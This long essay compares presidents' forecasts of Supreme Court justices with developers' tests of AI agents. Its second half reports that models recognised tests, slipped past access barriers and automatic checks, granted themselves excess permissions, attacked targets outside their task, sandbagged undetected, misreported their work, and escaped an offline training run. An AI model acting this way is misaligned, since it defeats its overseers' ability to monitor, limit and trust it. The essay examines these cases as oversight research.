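Donald Trump made the Federalist Society's role public. Many conservatives distrusted him in 2016, and in May he published a list of eleven people he might put on the Court. Leonard Leo, a senior official of the society, helped him draw it up. A longer list in September included Gorsuch, and Trump added Kavanaugh and Barrett in November 2017. Cameron and Kastellec call publishing such a list during a campaign unprecedented. Conservatives could read the listed judges' opinions before deciding whether to vote for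 Trump.

Changes in the Senate also removed most of the advantage of a blank record, though such a record still left the president unsure how the nominee would rule. The elder Bush's advisers had liked Souter's blank record because it gave senators nothing to attack. In April 2017 Republican senators abolished the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees to confirm Gorsuch, so a president whose party controls the Senate no longer needs votes from the other party. Lynch cites Bird and McGee (2023), who studied judicial nominees in general and found that affiliation with the Federalist Society made almost no difference to a nominee's chance of confirmation before 2017 and raised it by roughly 20 percent afterwards.

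### Whether justices became more predictable

Earlier presidents often did very little vetting of nominees. Herbert Hoover spent just a few hours selecting candidates for each of his three vacancies, according to Arora's *Making the Supreme Court*, a Princeton University article about Cameron and Kastellec's book of the same name. Sherman Minton, whose retirement later opened the seat for Brennan, got it by walking into the White House and asking Truman. Reagan assigned the work to lawyers in the Justice Department and the White House.

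To test whether the extra work helped, Cameron and Kastellec (2021), in a draft chapter of *Making the Supreme Court*, averaged each justice's Martin-Quinn scores by decade. They counted a justice as misplaced if a Republican appointee's average was below zero or a Democratic appointee's was above zero. The share of misplaced justices was 59 percent in the 1940s and 64 percent in the 1950s, then ranged from 25 to 33 percent between the 1960s and the 1990s. In the 2000s, only two of the twelve justices, Stevens and Souter, were misplaced, and in the 2010s none were.

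Counting appointments shows the change more clearly, because one misplaced justice can appear in several decades. Eighteen new justices joined the Court from Warren in 1953 to Souter in 1990, and six (Warren, Brennan, White, Blackmun, Stevens and Souter) were misplaced in at least one decade. None of the eleven appointed after Souter has been. If the old rate of one in three had continued, the chance of none in eleven would have been about 1 percent. But Blackmun took around ten years to become misplaced, and four of the eleven have served less time than that. Leaving them out raises the chance to about 6 percent.

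Being on the expected side of zero is also an easy test to pass. Kennedy passed it in the 2010s, although he was below zero in a few terms.

Careful selection may not be the only cause. Cameron and Kastellec concede that the pattern is "not knock-down proof", because the two parties' lawyers may have moved so far apart that a president could choose at random from his own side and get much the same result. They think this is improbable, but the Democratic record makes it look more plausible than they allow. They report that Democratic platforms asked mostly for diversity and made few policy demands, and no Democratic president has campaigned on a list like Trump's. Yet the last misplaced Democratic appointee was White, whom Kennedy chose in 1962.

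Cameron and Kastellec also tried to link selection to votes directly. They gave each justice one point for each of the Super-Tech's four credentials and compared the total with the distance between the justice's positions and the appointing president's. Each extra point went with slightly closer agreement, but in the simplest comparisons the effect was not statistically significant. Those comparisons also leave out Stevens, who has all four credentials and ended up further from his president than almost anyone. Gerald Ford did not mind, and wrote in 2005 that he would let history judge his time in office by that one appointment. His letter is a good reason to doubt that distance measures disappointment, but a weak reason to exclude Stevens from a study of how far justices end up from their presidents. The points would not have helped Nixon foresee Blackmun's votes either, since Blackmun has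 three points and Clarence Thomas has two.

The effect becomes significant in an instrumental-variable analysis, a technique for separating a cause from things that merely accompany it. The instrument is the number of demands about the Court in the president's party platform, which works only if platforms affect votes through the four credentials alone. But the same draft argues that platforms also led presidents to screen nominees for their views on abortion and crime, which the credentials do not record.

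The results on those demands are more convincing. Republican platforms since 1980 have called for judges opposed to abortion. Cameron and Kastellec estimate that Republican appointees chosen under such a platform had an 85 percent chance of voting conservatively in an abortion case, compared with 43 percent for other Republican appointees. The first group was also 16 points more likely to vote conservatively in all other cases, so the demand itself may account for about 26 points of the 42-point difference. The equivalent figure for law-and-order demands is only 8 points.

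Even the abortion estimate should be treated with caution, because the comparison group is small and includes Brennan, Stevens and Blackmun, who wrote *Roe*. The justices chosen under anti-abortion platforms include O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter, who together kept *Roe* from being overturned in 1992. A president could look for an opponent of abortion rights because of his party's platform and still fail to choose one.

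### Do Federalist Society justices drift right?

Lynch argues that affiliates of the society become more conservative on the Court while other Republican appointees become less so. He studied Republican-appointed justices who served between the 1982 and 2021 terms. For each justice and term, he subtracted the justice's first-term Martin-Quinn score from that term's score and divided by the years served. Alito went from 1.422 in his first term to 2.473 sixteen years later, an average drift of 0.066 a year.

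Lynch then used a regression to control for the justice's starting position, religion, term, number of affiliated colleagues and whether he was chief justice. On average, affiliates drifted right by about 0.05 points a year and other justices drifted left by about 0.07. At those rates, the gap between the two groups would reach about 1.8 points after fifteen years, more than the distance between Alito and Kavanaugh in 2021.

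Lynch thinks this is group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to push one another towards more extreme views. But his results give that explanation little support, because affiliates did not drift faster when more of them were on the Court.

Lynch's sample is small. It includes fifteen justices, seven of them affiliates, but leaves out Warren Burger, who served until 1986. Three of the seven affiliates had joined the Court since 2017, so the evidence about long careers comes from Scalia, Thomas, Roberts and Alito. Epstein and colleagues had found that Scalia moved right and Thomas did not move. Roberts has moved towards the centre, but he is the only affiliate who has been chief justice, so part of his movement can be attributed to the job in the regression.

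The regression has 241 observations, but they are repeated measurements of the same fifteen justices, and each year's average drift overlaps heavily with the previous year's. Lynch groups the observations by justice to account for this, but that correction is unreliable with so few groups.

Religion also makes the effect of affiliation hard to isolate. Being Catholic was associated with a rightward drift of about 0.1 points a year, nearly as large as the one associated with affiliation. Six of the seven affiliates are Catholic, compared with only Kennedy and Brennan among the other eight justices. Separating the two effects therefore depends on those two and on Gorsuch, the seventh affiliate, whom Lynch counts as Protestant and who had served about five years.

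The effect of Federalist Society affiliation is also hard to separate from that of the appointment date. Every Republican appointee since Souter has been an affiliate, and presidents chose all of them after the Souter and Miers disappointments or while paying more attention to ideology. Lynch's figures could equally well mean that the society keeps its members conservative or that presidents picked firmer conservatives and used the society to find them.

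### Roberts in 2012 and Gorsuch in 2020

One famous test of the new system before Trump's second term was Roberts's vote in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). He joined the Court's four liberals to uphold the main part of Barack Obama's health care law, the requirement that most people have insurance or pay a penalty. He agreed with the other conservatives that Congress could not impose the requirement under its power over interstate commerce, but decided that the penalty was a lawful tax.

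Conservatives were furious when John Roberts voted to uphold the Affordable Care Act in 2012, and some compared him to Souter. But Congress passed the law more than a year after George W. Bush left office, so Bush could not have considered it when he appointed Roberts. Roberts later wrote the opinions that weakened the Voting Rights Act in 2013, ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023 and gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution in 2024. A better case for calling him a disappointment is *Dobbs* (2022), in which he voted to uphold Mississippi's abortion law but would not join the five justices who overturned *Roe*.

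Gorsuch surprised people by applying the method conservatives had chosen him for. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), he wrote for six justices that a 1964 ban on firing people because of their sex protected gay and transgender workers. He reasoned that if an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex is part of the reason. Alito replied that nobody in 1964 would have understood the law that way.

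Trump had promised a justice in the mould of Scalia, who urged judges to follow a law's words instead of what lawmakers intended. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), Gorsuch wrote for the Court that federal law bars firing workers for being gay or transgender, and he quoted Scalia's 1998 statement that laws often reach beyond the main evil lawmakers had in mind. Trump's administration had argued the other side, but Trump said the Court had ruled and he would live with it.

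A single vote like this is weak evidence that a president misjudged someone. If a justice has a 90 percent chance of voting the president's way in each of thirty important cases, the president should expect three disappointing votes and has about a 4 percent chance of seeing none. Souter was different because he came to vote against his appointing president's preferences in most important cases.

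Trump correctly predicted how his appointees would vote on the question his supporters cared about most. He said during a 2016 debate that his appointments would lead to the end of *Roe*, and in 2022 Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett all voted to overturn it. Few presidents have made such a specific prediction in public before choosing a nominee.

### The rulings against Trump

Trump lost several major cases during his second term, and his three appointees did not divide the same way each time.

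| Case | Gorsuch | Kavanaugh | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump v. Illinois* (December 2025), National Guard troops in the Chicago area | For Trump | Against | Against |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), worldwide tariffs | Against | For Trump | Against |
| *Trump v. Barbara* (June 2026), birthright citizenship | For Trump | Against | Against |
| Mail-ballot restrictions (September 2026) | Against | Against | Against |

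In *Learning Resources* the Court ruled 6–3 that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent and listed other laws that might justify the tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump lashes out at his own Supreme Court picks over tariff ruling*.

*Barbara* concerned Trump's order denying citizenship to babies born in the United States to parents who were there illegally or temporarily. Five justices held that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order* reports that Kavanaugh, the sixth vote, relied on a federal statute instead. *Takeaways from the Supreme Court's rebuke of Trump on birthright citizenship* (Fritze and Cole, 2026) notes that Barrett was the only conservative besides Roberts to join his opinion in full. Gorsuch joined Thomas's dissent of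 nearly 100 pages.

The table exaggerates how often the three oppose Trump, because it includes only cases he lost. Boston 25 News' *Trump and the court* counts nearly two dozen victories for him in emergency appeals, which allowed him to continue much of his immigration crackdown. The Court also gave presidents the power to fire the heads of many independent agencies.

Erin Murphy, a former Roberts clerk, told a panel at Georgetown that most of those wins would have come out the same way under any administration, because they achieved long-standing aims of the conservative legal movement. When Trump wants what the movement has long wanted, a justice's commitment to its ideas looks like loyalty to him. The two loyalties conflicted over tariffs, because the movement's ideas also include limiting the president's power to act without Congress.

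The split between Gorsuch and Kavanaugh over tariffs also fits their earlier writing. As an appeals judge in 2016, Gorsuch attacked deference to the executive's reading of the law. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied its requirement of clear permission from Congress in foreign policy cases. Dorf linked executive branch experience to reliable conservatism, and Barrett is the only one of the three without it. But three people are far too few to test his rule, and Kavanaugh, who spent years in the Bush White House, voted against Trump three times out of four.

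### What Trump said he had expected

Trump's reactions suggest he hoped for something his advisers had not been selecting for. On the day of the tariff ruling, he called the justices in the majority "disloyal to the Constitution", according to The New Republic's *Trump Attacks Conservative Supreme Court Justices Who Blocked Tariffs*. He declined to say whether he regretted nominating Gorsuch and Barrett, and called Kavanaugh a "genius".

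By May Trump's complaint was more personal. In a post quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Vents Gorsuch and Coney Barrett 'Hurt' Him and the USA 'Badly'*, he accepted that justices should decide cases correctly but said it was fine for them to be "loyal to the person that appointed them". In September, after the mail-ballot ruling, he wrote that "these are not the people I interviewed". According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Unravels at His Own SCOTUS Justices Voting Against Him*, he told Time in October that he regretted all three appointments, including Kavanaugh's. He said he had expected "loyalty" and "good decisions", and expressed some admiration for the three liberals because they vote together.

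These remarks are much better documented than Eisenhower's, but they also came after the votes. Trump's 2016 promise is better evidence of what he expected. It was about Scalia's approach to the law and about abortion, and Trump's three appointees have mostly ruled as he promised.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Putting Trump's Backlash Against The Tariff Ruling In Context* (2026) blames Trump's advisers for the tariff vote, arguing that they found nominees who wanted to move power from the executive to Congress and the courts, while Trump would have preferred justices who favoured a strong president. The blog also argues that Democratic appointees almost never cast the deciding vote for a conservative result, with a few partial exceptions such as Stephen Breyer's vote to keep a Ten Commandments monument at the Texas Capitol.

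Trump has had no chance to apply the lesson in his second term. Datoc and Lim (2026), in *Trump already has a short list*, reported in July that he had several candidates in mind, but Alito confirmed in August that he was staying for another term (ABC News, *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court*, 2026). Democrats won control of the Senate in November. Stanton (2026), in *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity*, reported that Trump had made no appointment in his second term and might now be unable to make one. The outgoing Republican Senate could still confirm someone before January if a seat opened suddenly. In 2020, the Senate confirmed Barrett in about a month.

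### Whether predictable justices are a good thing

Voters also have an interest in predictable justices. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl (not the Dahl who scored Trump's list in 2020) argued that the Court rarely stays out of step with the national majority for long. Presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average, so voters who kept winning elections would soon get a Court that shared their views. Dahl's argument holds only if justices vote roughly as the presidents who chose them expected. People who voted for Eisenhower in 1952 because they disliked the New Deal, for example, had no say in his choice of Brennan.

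The opposing argument starts from Hamilton's reason for giving judges permanent office. If judges are to enforce the Constitution against the president and Congress, it seems to defeat the purpose for the president and Senate to know in advance how they will rule. An unpredictable justice may also have listened to the arguments and changed his mind, as Blackmun did about the death penalty.

But Hamilton worried about judges who would please whoever could renew or end their terms, and a justice who votes as everyone forecast can still be independent in that sense. Gorsuch's vote on tariffs was fairly easy to predict, and Trump could do nothing about it except complain. Elena Kagan, one of the liberals who usually lose to the conservative majority, made a similar distinction in July when she said that the Court is conservative but not a rubber stamp for Trump (Birle, 2026, *Elena Kagan reiterates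 Supreme Court is not a 'puppet' for Trump administration*).

Choosing justices whose views about the law are predictable is compatible with Hamilton's aims for life tenure, but choosing them for personal loyalty would be much harder to reconcile with those aims. A president cannot threaten a justice, but he could look for one who would support him without being threatened.

Dahl's argument has its own weakness, because vacancies no longer come regularly. The eleven appointments since Souter average about one every 39 months, but they have been spread very unevenly among presidents. Trump appointed three justices in a four-year term after losing the popular vote, and has had none so far in his second. Clinton, the younger Bush and Obama appointed two each in eight years. The more predictable justices are, the more this unevenness matters, because a lucky president's advantage no longer fades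 as his appointees drift from his views.

Cameron and Kastellec's simulations suggest that the Court's median will probably remain conservative through the 2040s. The simulations assume that every new justice will be reliably liberal or conservative. Eighteen-year terms, with a seat opening every two years, would give each president two appointments per term, close to what Dahl had assumed. According to Arora, Cameron and Kastellec calculate that term limits would at first swing the Court to the left and leave it roughly balanced by 2060.

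## Whether tests predict the conduct of AI systems given lasting authority

No AI system has held authority for decades, so nobody can check predictions of its conduct over a long tenure, as political scientists have done for justices. The evidence is indirect and comes from a few years of tests on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and from a handful of incidents in which a model behaved in ways that had not appeared in its developer's tests.

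The nearest counterpart to a justice is an AI delegate, an AI system that people have authorized to make decisions on their behalf. A delegate may also have persistent authority, which lasts without new approval for each decision. Companies have begun to offer something like this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced "always-on agents" called dots and added an appendix about them to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model that powers them.

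In one simulated task in that report, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every permission available on the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the requirement that a person approve each action. The job did not need such broad permissions, and Astra did not ask the user before granting them.

Whoever deploys an AI system with lasting authority is in the president's position, and a surprise is a difference between what that person expected and what the system does. The four explanations for surprising justices all have counterparts for AI systems.

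### Systems chosen for skill or price

Eisenhower picked Brennan mainly because he met requirements that had little to do with ideology. A company choosing an AI agent, a model that can act through software as well as answer questions, may do much the same. It will probably compare models on accuracy, speed and price, and leave questions of conduct to the developer. The company would then be relying on the developer's assurances as Bush relied on those of Souter's friends, though the developer also has a financial interest in the sale.

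The persistence that makes an AI agent attractive can also lead it to act in unexpected ways. OpenAI trained one internal model to work alone on hard problems for very long periods, and in 2026 the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around it.

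Developers consider conduct when they decide what to release, and they examine it at far greater length than Eisenhower's advisers examined Warren's views. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but released it anyway because Astra had done better than Sol in tests of whether it respected restrictions. The soundness of that decision depended on how well the tests predicted Astra's behavior in use.

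### Tests that a model can recognise

Many people suspected in 1990 that Souter was putting on a show for senators. Developers have better grounds for a similar suspicion about AI models, because current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and sometimes note there that the situation looks like a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run.

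Apollo tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days and found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6 percent.

One of Apollo's tests was a simulated research project in which the model could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because Astra had recognised many of the tests as tests and Apollo had had little time.

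Some simple arithmetic helps to show how far evaluation awareness could distort such a result. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate *r* when it does not. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, researchers will see misconduct at a rate of

(1 − *a*) × *r*

If Astra recognised half of the runs in the data test as tests, its real rate would be 0.34 percent, still far below Sol's. If it recognised 99 percent of them and mentioned this only half the time, its real rate would be 17 percent. So recognition that a model doesn't write down matters much more than recognition that it does. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks Astra often recognised tests without saying so, which is hard to prove or disprove from written reasoning.

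OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by using material that looked less like a test. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new last step. Another model simulated the responses of real software. A monitor then flagged misconduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

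The replays were fairly realistic. A judge model comparing each replay with the original mistook the replay for the original 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be chance. Astra's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without any task in which either model had shown evaluation awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some of the better evidence that Astra had improved, although it covers only one company's coding work and could exclude only the awareness that the models wrote down.

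Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises and found that it sometimes attacked software outside the exercise. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the setting was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the results exaggerate the danger. The institute did not know how much this affected the results. It also noted that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had gone beyond what their instructions allowed after wrongly concluding that parts of a real environment were fake.

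So a model that recognises a test is not necessarily concealing something worse. Activists on both sides wrongly assumed that Souter was hiding his real views. Still, OpenAI does not rely on fixed tests alone. In December it explained in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that it also monitors models during training and use and runs adversarial audits, and it discussed the limits of each method.

### What can change in a delegate

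Blackmun changed his mind about the death penalty after watching it operate for more than twenty years. A language model can't change in that way by itself. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds, and ordinary use doesn't change them, even after a million cases.

Developers often replace their models, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, and later released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A justice remains the same person, but a customer who gave an agent authority that summer and accepted every upgrade would soon have had a different model doing the same job. Each new model needs a new forecast, because an upgrade can improve a model's skill while making its conduct worse, as OpenAI said happened with GPT-6.1.

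The customer could keep the old model as long as the developer kept running it. That would prevent one kind of change, but the agent could still change through its memory. Many agents save notes and read them later, and a note can have the effect of a new instruction. For example, an agent that records that a manager once approved a payment without an invoice may treat this as permission the next time. A test on a fresh copy of the agent can't cover notes it hasn't written yet.

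An agent can also lose track of its goal during a single long task, because the text it works from keeps growing and the original instructions become a small part of it. Researchers call this goal drift. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their written instructions and then put them in situations that pulled them towards other goals. Some of the tests ran to more than 100,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), about the length of a novel.

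One of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted so little that Arike and colleagues thought their tests were too simple to measure how susceptible it was, and they recommended longer and more complex tasks. They tested only goals given to the agents as instructions, not goals that training might have produced. Ideological drift in justices is closer to drift from trained goals, because nobody assigns justices a goal.

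A year later, OpenAI had a model that could work for days or weeks. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which the simpler tests had barely revealed. After OpenAI trained the new model to remember instructions better, the model followed them for longer.

A run of several weeks is still very short compared with a justice's decades on the Court, and forecasts of justices' positions were already much less precise by the tenth term. Researchers have no comparable figure for AI delegates, because no model has stayed in one job for ten years.

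### A long-running model and a conflict of instructions

Frankfurter's belief in deferring to legislatures looked liberal in some cases and conservative in others. Persistence in an AI agent can likewise be a virtue when the obstacle is a difficult proof and a fault when it is a security barrier.

OpenAI tested its long-running model and then let some employees use it under supervision. In July, OpenAI reported that the model had misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

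In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a way through a barrier that cut it off from outside services. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

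In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, so it disguised the next one. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the check.

That openness counts against the idea that the earlier tests failed because the model was hiding its intentions. More likely, they failed because they suited models that worked for shorter periods and gave up sooner. Nobody had seen what such a persistent model would do after being blocked for an hour.

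OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out.

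OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards for several weeks. But tests written after a failure are best at catching the same failure again. After 1992, Republicans learned to check for another Souter, and the justices they chose voted to overturn *Roe*. Two of Trump's appointees later voted against his tariffs, an issue his advisers had not selected them on.

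A period of supervised use can also end before the cases that would reveal how an AI system behaves. Warren and Brennan both served for months under recess appointments before the Senate confirmed them, Warren eleven weeks before *Brown* and Brennan less than three months before *Jencks*. Senators could have watched both men at work and still learned very little about the decisions that followed.

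### When two sets of tests disagree

OpenAI and the AI Security Institute both tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of its task, and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's tests but worse in the institute's tests of simulated attacks. The institute's figures here come from Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

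| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by a reviewing model | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software suppliers | AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |

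Both testers switched off protections that OpenAI uses in its products, so none of these figures estimates how often customers would see such behaviour. OpenAI also deliberately made the planted targets tempting by putting them beside hacking problems so hard that Astra solved only 1.3 percent of them.

A reader who saw only the third row would have expected Astra to leave outside targets alone. OpenAI had warned against that conclusion because the test covered just two planted targets in one kind of exercise. The company had not trained Astra on that test, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That training seems to have carried over better to the planted targets than to the institute's scenario, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the problem had failed.

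Small changes in the wording of the rules made a large difference. In one set of the institute's runs, where the rules of the exercise did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499. When the rules more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. A deployer who writes very clear rules may therefore get much better conduct. But nobody can write a rule for a situation they haven't thought of, and an agent that runs for a long time will meet many such situations.

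Justices also look different when their colleagues change, and an AI agent may behave differently when it meets other agents. In an OpenAI test, an agent with an ordinary browsing task could find a message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged in 27 percent and followed none. OpenAI said its tests did not measure how readily agents working for the same user would talk to one another, although it had noticed them doing so internally.

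### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's tests raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to put in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, in October 2026. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company had paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, testers found that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. But it was less likely than before to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it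 within its authority. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

The tests did better here than with the long-running model, partly because OpenAI knew by then what to look for. By September it had seen a persistent model get around restrictions, and it was measuring both that behavior and the accuracy of its models' reports. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and adds that the Journal did not identify them.

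Nobody can say how accurate this forecast was, because customers never used the model. Forecasts about nominees whom the Senate rejected can't be checked either. Bork might have voted as his opponents feared, but he never served on the Supreme Court. If developers hold back models that do badly in tests, the public evidence about how well tests predict conduct will come only from models that passed.

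OpenAI can use the shelved model's base to train later models, according to *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the model had performed much like GPT-6 Astra in most tests of conduct but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 did, so a given test result is slightly weaker evidence than before.

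### Asking a model what a nominee would not answer

A developer can ask a model questions that nominees refuse to answer, and can ask them thousands of times. Bush had only one conversation with Souter to judge from, and nobody will ever have evidence from repeated tests of how a nominee would rule on abortion. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, put Astra through almost the same exercise about a thousand times and learned how often it broke the rules and which sentence in the instructions changed that rate.

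Large numbers of tests can measure rare misconduct well if the tests resemble the job. Astra had 34 serious flags in the replayed coding tasks, or about one in every 1,600 tasks. At that rate, an agent with the same chance of a serious fault on every task would have about a 47 percent chance of at least one in 1,000 tasks, and a 99.8 percent chance in 10,000. A president could accept that rate in a justice who decides only a few dozen important cases a year, but an agent may complete 10,000 tasks in a week.

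Even a perfect score leaves some room for trouble. Apollo ran the falsified-data test another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra did not falsify anything. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is about

*e*^(−*np*)

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests, with a failure probability of *p* each, falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So 20,000 tests without a failure would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above 3 in 20,000, or 0.015 percent. A rate just under that limit would still mean about 150 failures in a million decisions. The calculation also assumes that the decisions are like the tests, which becomes doubtful over a long tenure.

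### Switching a delegate off

A deployer's biggest advantage over a president is that it can take an AI system out of service. Eisenhower could only complain about Warren, but OpenAI paused its long-running model, fixed some of its faults and brought it back. OpenAI has since become faster at stopping models. On September 20, a model in training that was supposed to work offline exploited a flaw in network settings to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by November the company had a control that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

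Being able to stop an agent makes no difference until somebody notices a problem and gives the order. OpenAI was supervising its models closely in all these incidents, but a business that has left an agent running for years may supervise it much less. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry that its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

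A deployer can also give up the power to remove an AI system. For instance, someone might want a system to run a trust fund for fifty years, protected from interference by the donor's heirs. The system would then have something like a justice's tenure, for the reasons Hamilton gave, and the people who appointed it would depend on their original forecast of its conduct, as Eisenhower did.

### Motives and copies

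Presidents misjudge justices even with a lifetime's experience of other people. Lincoln knew that Salmon Chase wanted to be president and could guess how that ambition would affect him. Nobody understands a language model in that way. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears there and less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI also found that when researchers told Astra to do badly in a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

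That finding came from experiments in which researchers asked for the behaviour, so it doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted. But OpenAI conceded, in a passage quoted by the AI newsletter Transformer, that if the model tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

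Outside researchers have started to check OpenAI's tests from inside the company. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot to find out how well the company's tests capture deception and manipulation. Presidents have had no comparable check. Friends and patrons vouched for Souter, and no one had the job of finding out how accurate their forecasts usually were.

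Copying an AI model creates a risk that presidents do not face. Suppose a president had appointed all nine justices and each had a 10 percent chance of disappointing him on an important question. If they chose independently, the chance that a majority would disappoint him would be about 0.09 percent. If the nine were copies of one model, and the fault was in its weights and always showed up, the chance would be 10 percent. Real justices are not independent, especially when one president chose them for similar reasons, but they differ enough to reduce the risk. Trump's three appointees split in three of the four major cases he lost.

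Copies of a model don't always act alike either. Astra attacked outside targets in only about 12 percent of the runs whose rules did not mention the internet, though every run used the same weights. This randomness makes a disaster in any single copy less likely, but it also makes a fault easy to miss in a short trial. At the same rate, a thousand copies doing the same kind of task would produce about 120 attacks.

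Something on that scale happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use to share models. OpenAI said more than 1,000 agents were involved, and Free Press Journal reported that they came from two models.
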